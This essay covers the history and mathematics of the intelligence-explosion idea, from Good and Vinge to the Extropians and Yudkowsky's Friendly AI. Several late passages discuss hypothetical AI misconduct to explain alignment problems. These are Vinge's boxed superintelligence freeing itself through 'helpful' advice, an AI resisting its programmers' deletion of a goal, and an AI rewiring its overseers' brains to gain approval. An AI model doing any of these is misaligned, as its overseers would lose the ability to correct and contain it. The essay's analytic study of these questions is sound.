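# The intelligence explosion: the futurists who prepare for it, their arguments and their critics

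## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which build still better ones, faster and faster, until machines far exceed human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. For decades it occupied a few scientists, philosophers and science fiction writers, and a loose movement of futurists who thought somebody should prepare for it. It has since gained attention at AI companies. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for one. The co-authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

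Writers use the phrase for different events. Chan and colleagues use it for AI progress that would otherwise take years happening in months or less. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it for a process in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one until some generation reaches superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. AI progress could accelerate for a year or two and stop well short of that, so evidence for an acceleration is not automatically evidence that AI will reach superintelligence.

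Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower milestone. It means AI that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary considerably. For his own human-level milestone, Chalmers requires only that a system be as intelligent as an average person, while other writers require expert performance across many professions.

### The feedback loop

AI research is intellectual work, which people do by thinking up algorithms, writing code, running experiments and arguing about the results. If an AI system becomes good enough to take over part of that work, it helps to produce a better AI system, which can take over more of the work or do it faster, and the cycle repeats. A better tractor doesn't help engineers design the next tractor, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge a precedent in computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. They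 think AI may differ in how much of the work the product could end up doing. As machines replace humans in more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger part of it.

Chalmers gives a purer version of Good's argument. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines, so it can design a machine better than any that humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design a machine better than itself, and that machine can do the same. The argument assumes that we can compare intelligence between systems, which Chalmers admits is open to question, and that skill at designing machines keeps growing with intelligence.

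"Better" can mean cleverer, faster or more numerous. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines of unchanged ability design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next processors sooner. Either could happen without the other. A company can also run many copies of one model at once, limited by its compute, the computing power it uses to train AI models, run them and carry out experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at roughly today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

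Improvements can come from hardware or software. New chips take years because they need factories, but a better algorithm can be used in further research almost immediately. Much recent writing therefore focuses on a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better algorithms alone, running on a fixed stock of chips.

The usual name for the loop is recursive self-improvement, but people define it so differently that they can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term even where humans still do almost all of the work and the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, it has been under way for years. The Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for AI that repeatedly helps to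 build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not achieved this in August 2026, because humans still chose the research goals and checked the results. Even so, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic had made two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year, mostly thanks to AI assistance. Salvaggio, a critic, asks what the "self" in the phrase is, which is a fair question because the term also covers an AI system that builds an entirely new one and leaves itself unchanged.

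### A worked example

Whether the loop runs away depends heavily on how long each turn takes. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the work. The second generation then takes 6 months, the third takes 3, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. The total approaches 24 months but never passes it, so on paper infinitely many generations fit inside two years.

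Now suppose that each generation takes 10% longer than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones need more experiments. Every system still improves on its predecessor and helps to build its successor, but progress slows down despite this feedback. The tenth generation takes 28 months and arrives almost 16 years after the start.

| Each generation takes | Fifth generation ready after | Tenth generation ready after | What follows |
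|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as the last | 23 months | just under 24 months | all generations fit within 24 months |
| 10% less time than the last | 49 months | 78 months | all generations fit within 10 years |
| the same time as the last | 60 months | 120 months | one generation a year, indefinitely |
| 10% more time than the last | 73 months | 191 months | ever longer waits |

The two middle cases, 10% less and 10% more, look similar for the first few generations and then diverge completely. Most of the dispute about intelligence explosions is over which kind of case holds. The existence of a feedback loop does not settle the dispute because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, feedback alone does not determine the growth law.

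A research workforce that grows larger, faster and more able shortens the generations. Chan and colleagues name four things that lengthen them. Discoveries get harder to find as a field matures, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute and training needs data, and both may run short. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Finally, some steps simply take time, above all training a large model, which can currently last three months or more.

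Economists use a single number, the returns to research, or *r*, to weigh the growth of the research workforce against the increasing difficulty of discoveries. It is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all of the research and nothing else gets in the way, progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, keeps its pace when *r* is exactly 1, and slows down when *r* is below 1.

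Ord adds some complications to the halving case. Generation times have to shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second a half of that, the third a third, the fourth a quarter and so on, the times fall towards zero but their total grows without limit. Even so, a thousand generations would take only about seven and a half years. The size of each improvement matters too. If successive generations add 10 points of ability, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, however many generations there are.

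Ord also thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If the halving example had a floor of three months, the length of a long training run, the times would be 12, 6, 3, 3, 3 and so on, and the tenth generation would arrive after 42 months instead of about 24. Development would settle at four generations a year and continue at that rate until the improvements themselves ran out. Someone who lived through this might not care much that the pace stayed finite, since work that once took a year would take three months.

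### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the discussion of an intelligence explosion uses the wider term "technological singularity", meaning a point at which technical change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American theorist of AI and one of the chief advocates of the intelligence explosion idea, complained that people were mixing separate theses together under the word "singularity", and sorted the theses into three schools.

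The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that each advance in technology helps produce the next, so technology advances faster than people intuitively expect. The strong form of this view holds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which can be used to predict roughly when a technology will arrive. An exponential grows by the same factor in every period. Recent AI progress illustrates such growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 4.5 a year, and that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Human researchers with a great deal of money can produce even these startling rates without a runaway feedback loop.

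The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge is associated with the event horizon view. He argues that nobody of human intelligence can predict what happens once greater intelligences are at work, just as you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to predict its moves. This claim does not depend on how fast change happens.

The intelligence explosion proper is the thesis of Good and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky later called the mechanism "cognitive reinvestment" and used the term in the heading of the opening chapter of a long paper on its growth rates. The 2007 essay compares the mechanism to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, the process runs away, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

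These theses support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Anyone who extends today's curve for computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who holds that no such prediction is possible, and Good, whose account implies that progress would by then have far exceeded the curve. The distinction also affects what counts as evidence, because a steady exponential, however steep, has a constant doubling time, whereas a feedback explosion requires doubling times that shrink.

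The confusion has continued since the essay was published. Axios quotes one leading figure in the industry as saying "We are in the Singularity", while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Mathematicians use "singularity" in an even stricter sense, for a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the halving example. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The models are meant to fit for a while and then break down.

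### Whether, when and how fast

One can believe that an intelligence explosion is possible and still expect it to be far off or gradual. Chalmers gives each step of his argument its own time limit. He argues that human-level AI will come "before long", by which he means within centuries, that AI beyond the most intelligent human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will come within decades of that. Each step assumes that there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to prevent the research. In 2010 he thought the argument deserved to be taken seriously. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over a half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

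A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named milestone. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is called "fast" if it lasts days to months and "slow" if it lasts years or more, though the technologist Ramez Naam also counts a year as fast in his sceptical essay of September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* Timelines and takeoff speeds vary independently. Human-level AI might arrive in 2028 and take twenty years to reach superintelligence, or arrive in 2090 and take a week.

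Mixing up the questions leads to bad inferences in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. His failed forecast is evidence about timelines, but very little evidence about whether the loop would run away once AI could do the research. But a possibility with no date is hard to refute, and an advocate can retreat to it whenever a forecast fails. Chalmers guards against a version of this by limiting "defeaters" to things that keep intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have. If the term covered anything that stops a singularity, his conclusion would be nearly trivial.

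Separating the questions also shows where people disagree. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he denies that this feedback loop is close to running away, because on his reading of the data it would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam and Chan's group therefore disagree about how far AI is from the threshold and how quickly it is getting closer, and both call for better data.

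Rapid progress in AI is also distinct from rapid progress in other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval all take time. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a critic of the hypothesis, divides it into four steps, any of which a reader could reject: AI gains the ability to improve itself, its intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, it becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than its makers, and the result is a fundamental break in human history.

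### The people who prepare for it

The futurists who expect an intelligence explosion, or think it likely enough to prepare for, have never formed a single organisation. The early ones were mostly transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford later became centres for work on the idea. Much of the present work comes from Forethought, a research organisation to which MacAskill and Moorhouse belong, from the AI Futures Project, which publishes dated scenarios and forecasts, and from staff of the AI companies. These futurists disagree about most things beyond the premise that an explosion is likely enough to prepare for. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate of the Oxford institute, debated the speed of an explosion with Yudkowsky of MIRI, which published their book-length exchange as Hanson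 and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Many think the outcome depends entirely on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In their view, humanity loses control for good if alignment fails, and AI solves the remaining problems if it succeeds. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view, and also worry about new weapons and about who will control an obedient superintelligence. Ord lists possible responses, from careful monitoring to bans on certain approaches. Although some of them work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion.

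## The first statements of the idea, 1951 to 1993

Several people developed the idea of an intelligence explosion over about forty years, each contributing part of it. Their contributions appeared in a radio talk, an obituary, a monograph on the brain, a management journal and an essay for a NASA symposium.

### Turing and von Neumann

In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who had worked out the theory of the modern computer, gave a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) argued against the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. Turing proposed to build a fairly simple machine and educate it. Its memory would hold every statement it had made or received and every move in its games, indexed so that it could find similar past situations. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using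 one key for pleasure and another for pain. Turing thought that late in its education the machine would probably work out for itself how best to choose between conflicting lessons from experience. This is the closest the talk comes to self-improvement, since the machine revises its own methods but doesn't design a successor.

Turing then asked what would follow if such machines were possible. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. He gave no date and no reason why progress should accelerate. Machines that improved at a steady pace would also overtake people eventually, so his prediction does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

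The word "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, another founder of computing, but only at second hand. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by a mathematician who had been his friend for 25 years, recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam is paraphrasing, and he doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the words or mention thinking machines. The newsletter Telling the Future quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own remark. The passage shows that the two men discussed accelerating change, but it doesn't establish that von Neumann foresaw an intelligence explosion. Ulam also reports that von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were mostly "amazingly correct", but that afterwards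 he wrongly thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime code-breaking, provided the mechanism. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) traces it to a 1959 paper. Good (1962) described it in everyday terms in the anthology *The Scientist Speculates*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. We could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow.

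The famous statement came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, makes the case in a single paragraph, which we can set out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at designing machines.
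4. So it could design machines better than itself.
5. Conclusion: once an ultraintelligent machine exists, there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 also relies on people having designed the original machine, as Chalmers spells out. This makes the step plausible, although people might have found the design by luck, or after a search that even a very able machine could not shorten much.

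Good's conclusion requires a long series of improvements, so it rests on an unstated premise that each new machine will be able to design a better one. A better machine is a better designer, but its task is also harder because it has to improve on a better machine. Suppose that producing a level 120 machine takes a level 110 designer, and producing a level 130 machine takes a level 125 designer. A level 110 machine can then build a level 120 machine, but that machine cannot build one of level 130. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but nothing in his definition of ultraintelligence rules this case out. Philosophers later stated the missing premise explicitly and argued over it. Yudkowsky, who expects an explosion, called the matter an open problem at the end of his paper on the growth rates.

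Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition applies only to the claim about the last invention, since the explosion would go ahead even if the machine were disobedient. The condition is also demanding, because we would rely on the machine to tell us how to control it, so it would have to cooperate before we knew how. People who quote Good often leave the condition out. The collection of his sayings at organism.earth, for example, ends the sentence at "need ever make".

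Good was in favour of building the machine. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on" its early construction. Most of the paper sets out a theory of how groups of brain cells store and recall meanings, because he believed that designers would first have to understand human thought better. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI. He declined to guess about later machines because he thought ultraintelligent machines would design them all on their own principles.

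### When growth becomes infinite

Good's paragraph has no equation in it. A simple one shows what his unstated premise has to deliver. Let *x* be the ability of the best machines, and suppose that it grows at a rate that depends on its present level:

dx/dt = c·xᵏ

Here *c* is a positive constant, and *k* measures how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by xᵏ and integrating from a starting level x₀ gives, for any *k* other than 1:

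x¹⁻ᵏ = x₀¹⁻ᵏ + (1 − k)·c·t

If *k* is below 1, *x* grows as a power of time, which is slower than exponential growth, and the percentage gain shrinks every year. With *k* at one half, for instance, *x* eventually grows as the square of time. If *k* equals 1, *x* grows exponentially, x = x₀·eᶜᵗ, with a constant doubling time.

If *k* is above 1, the exponent on the left is negative, so the left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of *x*. The right-hand side now falls steadily, and it reaches zero at a finite time. One divided by *x* can only reach zero if *x* becomes infinite, which happens at:

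T = 1 / ((k − 1)·c·x₀ᵏ⁻¹)

The quantity c·x₀ᵏ⁻¹ is the initial growth rate. If ability initially grows at 20% a year, it becomes infinite after 5 years when *k* is 2, 10 years when *k* is 1.5 and 50 years when *k* is 1.1. The table shows several cases with that initial rate and a starting level of 1.

| k | Level after 2 years | After 4 years | After 9 years | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
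| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.96 | 3.6 | never |
| 1 | 1.49 | 2.23 | 6.0 | never |
| 1.5 | 1.56 | 2.78 | 100 | after 10 years |
| 2 | 1.67 | 5.00 | – | after 5 years |

When *k* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the example of AI generations that take 12 months, then 6, then 3. But after two years the four cases are still so close that they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, which is a problem for anyone trying to forecast an explosion from a short record.

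The best-known attempt to fit such a curve shows that a long record does not remove the problem. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a paper on human population in *Science*. Animals in a crowded space usually compete, so their growth slows. The three researchers suggested that because people can talk to one another and cooperate, larger human populations might instead grow faster per head. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that they fitted this model to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. In the notation above, *k* came out at almost exactly 2.

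The typical error of the fit was about 7%, and the fitted population became infinite at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. The authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the data of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They were arguing for birth control and did not expect an infinite number of people. They joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

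The date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The curve had looked right for decades. Umpleby's 1987 piece was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994. According to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, the population fell below the curve around 2000. For 2020, the formula gave about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

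According to the post, the model failed because it set no limit on resources. The model did lack such a limit, but food did not run out. The mistaken assumption was that more people would mean faster growth per head. Two thousand years of data had not shown whether that relationship would continue if the way people lived changed. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s at about 2% a year and then declined, mainly because people chose to have smaller families. The formula required a rate of 3% by 1994, and the actual rate was about half that. The total population was still on schedule only because it had earlier grown faster than the formula predicted. Someone tracking the total would therefore have noticed the failure about thirty years later than someone tracking the growth rate.

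### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher on machine learning, applied the same kind of mathematics to AI. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones on the way to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. It describes a machine that could usefully work on its own improvement as a critical point, and reports that two attempts had failed. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko did well in several fields but could not devise good rules of thumb for itself, although Lenat remained optimistic.

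The model begins after those difficulties are over, when machines can do the work of human computer scientists. Let *s* be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with the original human community counted as 1. Let *p* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines. Solomonoff made two assumptions:

ds/dt = R·p

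(dp/dt)/p = A·s

The upper equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machine researchers. The lower one means that computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years, which sets *A* at 0.173. If the community doubles, the cost halves every two years instead. Combining the two gives:

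ds/dt = R + (A/2)·(s² − 1)

Once *s* is large, the squared term is so much larger than the others that the equation reduces to the case of *k* = 2. For any positive rate of spending, the community therefore reaches infinite size at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If a year's spending at the initial price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), reaching that point takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. An exact solution gives slightly shorter times. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from cheaper computing.

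Solomonoff estimated when this would happen. He guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the community, would cost 100 billion. If the cost kept halving, it would fall to 100 million after forty years. Spending 10 million dollars a year from then on would lead to the infinity point about 11 years later, or around 2036. Someone would first have to find a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years.

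He did not believe that growth would become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he named continued cheap computing as the critical assumption. He instead expected growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years. Even this estimate relies on the least trustworthy part of the curve, just before the infinity point. In his equation, the community is only about 12 times its original size one year before that point, and it reaches 100 times about six weeks before. A delay of a few months, such as the time needed to build a factory, would therefore upset the schedule.

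The assumption about research is even more generous. In the model, halving the cost of computing always takes four years of work by a community of the original size, however many halvings have gone before. This assumes that discoveries never get harder to find and that researchers never duplicate one another's work. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought that research might go faster than in the model, because two scientists who communicate very well achieve far more than two who work separately, and the parts of a single large machine would communicate better than any people can. But he also thought he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10.

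He wrote that a scientific community a hundred times larger would be like receiving relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology to us and predict the effects of our decisions, though he was not certain we would use the predictions wisely.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge combined Good's mechanism with von Neumann's word, "singularity". He first did so in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his own list of works, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He gave a fuller statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge recognised that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, but he saw the creation of greater than human intelligence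 as the essence of the singularity. He said he would be surprised if such an intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030.

He described four routes:

- People might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman entity.
- The links between computers and their users might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
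- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since one can fail without the others failing. But by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they are far from independent.

He supported the claim of sudden change with an analogy. Natural selection solves problems by trying out animals in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and us. The analogy makes rapid progress easier to imagine, but it does not show that the problems would stay easy enough for progress to remain rapid.

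Vinge considered how the singularity might fail to happen. Some participants at a 1992 workshop thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If the second group was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Good's unstated premise would then fail in the chip industry.

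Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because advances in automation bring such economic, military and even artistic advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought safety rules would fail for a similar reason. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able, and competition would favour the more dangerous versions. He also did not think we could lock the machine up. He asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free.

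The argument against a ban partly conflicts with the rest of the essay. Vinge insisted that a superhuman machine would be no more our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. If so, building it first does not bring the advantage that is supposed to make a ban futile. The argument works better for the earlier steps, while machines are still tools and each advance benefits whoever adopts it. A government that accepted both of Vinge's claims would have a reason to stop before the last step and to want its rivals to stop too, but it would have to know which step was the last. In late 2026 the blog Noahpinion quoted the passage and took the slightly more hopeful view that a sufficiently frightened world could slow AI down but not halt it completely.

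Vinge thought people could still influence the starting conditions, so he recommended what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers and networks to extend human minds. He expected this to be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the hardest problems of development are already solved in humans. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, that artists and machines work together more closely, and that software for decision-makers take guidance from its users as well as give it. He did not want less AI research, and he did not present amplification as a way to avoid the singularity. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all the projects on his list and might bring on the singularity before anything else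 did.

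## How a movement formed around the idea, 1988 to 2015

The Extropians, a Californian circle of optimists about technology, were the first people to organise around ideas like Vinge's. Their leader, Max More, had studied philosophy at Oxford and started the English cryonics movement, which freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, he moved to California for a doctorate and founded the Extropy Institute with Tom Bell. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy, meaning a system's intelligence, order and capacity to grow.

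The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into a flat in Culver City, planning to overcome the limits of biology and move out to the stars. According to *The Subculture*, they had their own handshake, which ended with both arms stretched towards the sky, and some came to events dressed as space colonists. Several changed their names, including Bell, who became Tom Morrow. They numbered about two hundred by 1990, when the institute opened. Their magazine published 17 issues between 1988 and 1996, and Reboil's *Extropy* lists the roboticist Hans Moravec and the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo among its contributors.

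An intelligence explosion was only one of the Extropians' interests. Their main contribution to the later movement was an email list, where people who had never met could argue about these interests for years. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* describes an archive of about 256,000 messages from 20 years. Contributors to the list included Robin Hanson; Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute; and Yudkowsky, then a teenager in Chicago.

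### In a hurry

Yudkowsky had come across Vinge's singularity in a library copy of *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he remembers thinking immediately that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. He was 17 when he announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the Extropians in November 1996. His message advertised an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*).

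Yudkowsky had two reasons for haste. First, as he recalled in a later essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he believed in 1997 that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand what was right better than people do. If so, there was little to gain by waiting. Second, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, which he thought the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore set 2010 as the target for a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, though he preferred 2005. These were deadlines for beating nanotechnology, and he said explicitly that they were not his estimate of the most likely date.

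The plan was for volunteers to write the core of the AI as open-source software. An industry would grow up around it by selling help with programming, beginning with an intelligent debugger. Yudkowsky thought AI was naturally suited to working with program code. The profits would draw in more developers, whose work would bring the seed AI closer. A non-profit institute would employ one or two full-time developers at first, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually fund it. If American law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

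Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's official purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders soon dropped the plan for an open-source industry in favour of a small private team, because Yudkowsky now thought a seed AI would need fewer resources. According to *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice the Foresight Institute published in 2001, the long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity".

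### Second thoughts

The word "Friendly" in that official purpose shows that Yudkowsky had already begun to doubt his moral reason for haste. He later identified his mistake as treating "right" as if it meant an argument that would persuade any possible mind. On this view, designers have to make a machine benevolent, because it can understand what people call right and have no motive to do it, just as a person can understand the rules of chess and not care who wins.

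For a while, Yudkowsky thought that making AI friendly would be fairly easy. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he expected even a reckless project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also still wanted AI to be built quickly, because he thought delay would let less careful people catch up. Cheaper computing makes AI easier to build, since brute force can replace insight, but he saw no reason why it should make AI easier to keep friendly.

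The more complete change came late in 2002, when Yudkowsky realised that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", as he recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He had always accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but he writes that he had thought the singularity itself was invulnerable. He now concluded that a project could do everything its makers thought they were supposed to do and still end in disaster, so safety had to come first, even if that meant losing the race.

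The Institute was slow to update its stated purpose. In 2007 the purpose became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI, and in 2010 the Institute added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, described the aim simply as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. But the Institute did not give up the idea of building the AI, and from 2013 its stated purpose included doing so "as necessary". In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that civilisation doesn't seem to be dealing with friendliness on its own, so the mission is to "just go do it".

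### How Friendly AI was supposed to work

*Creating Friendly AI*, which is nearly as long as a book, is the movement's first detailed attempt at what people now call alignment. Yudkowsky argued that designers should leave a wide safety margin, as bridge engineers do when they plan for loads far heavier than they expect. Designers should assume that the AI might go from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that nobody would be able to unplug it, and that its programmers had made fundamental philosophical mistakes. He argued that a list of rules would fail if the programmers had made such mistakes, so the AI has to want to find and correct them.

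He therefore divided the work into three problems. "Content" is getting a particular decision right, "acquisition" is building an AI that can learn what friendliness is, and "structure" is building one that wants to learn it. He thought only the last was unique to Friendly AI.

An example shows why the obvious design fails. Suppose an AI has three goals, which it takes to be correct by definition, and the programmers decide that the third was a mistake. If the AI lets them delete it, its future self will work towards only the other two. Judged by its present goals, that is worse than keeping all three, so the AI resists the correction, even without an instinct for self-preservation or a wish to rebel.

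Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, was to make the goals uncertain. The AI treats its present goals as guesses about something outside itself, much as a map is a guess about a territory, and treats what the programmers tell it as evidence. In his example, the AI thinks that an action is 90% likely to be friendly. It also has beliefs about how often programmers comment and how often they are wrong, which we can set out as 100,000 equally likely cases:

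| What the programmers do | Cases where the action is friendly | Cases where it is unfriendly | New probability that it is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| Call it unfriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Stay silent | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

One sentence from the programmers overturns a belief the AI held confidently. If they say nothing about an action, that is slight evidence in its favour, because they are quicker to comment on things they dislike. Such an AI has a reason to accept corrections, since they help it reach the goal it was uncertain about.

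But the AI could also wrongly conclude that its goal is simply the programmers' approval, and its best strategy may then be to rewire their brains so that they approve of everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary AI that offers to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brains. His answer was "causal validity semantics", under which the AI treats its whole design as the work of fallible people and tries to work out what they meant to achieve. According to a summary of *Creating Friendly AI* on the Alignment Forum, this should let the AI recover even from errors in the basic architecture of its goals.

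He did not show how to write such a program. He also admitted that the scheme is circular, since the AI believes that the programmers know what friendliness is because they told it so. The idea of uncertain goals outlasted the rest of the design, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later made a mathematical version of it central to his proposals for safe AI.

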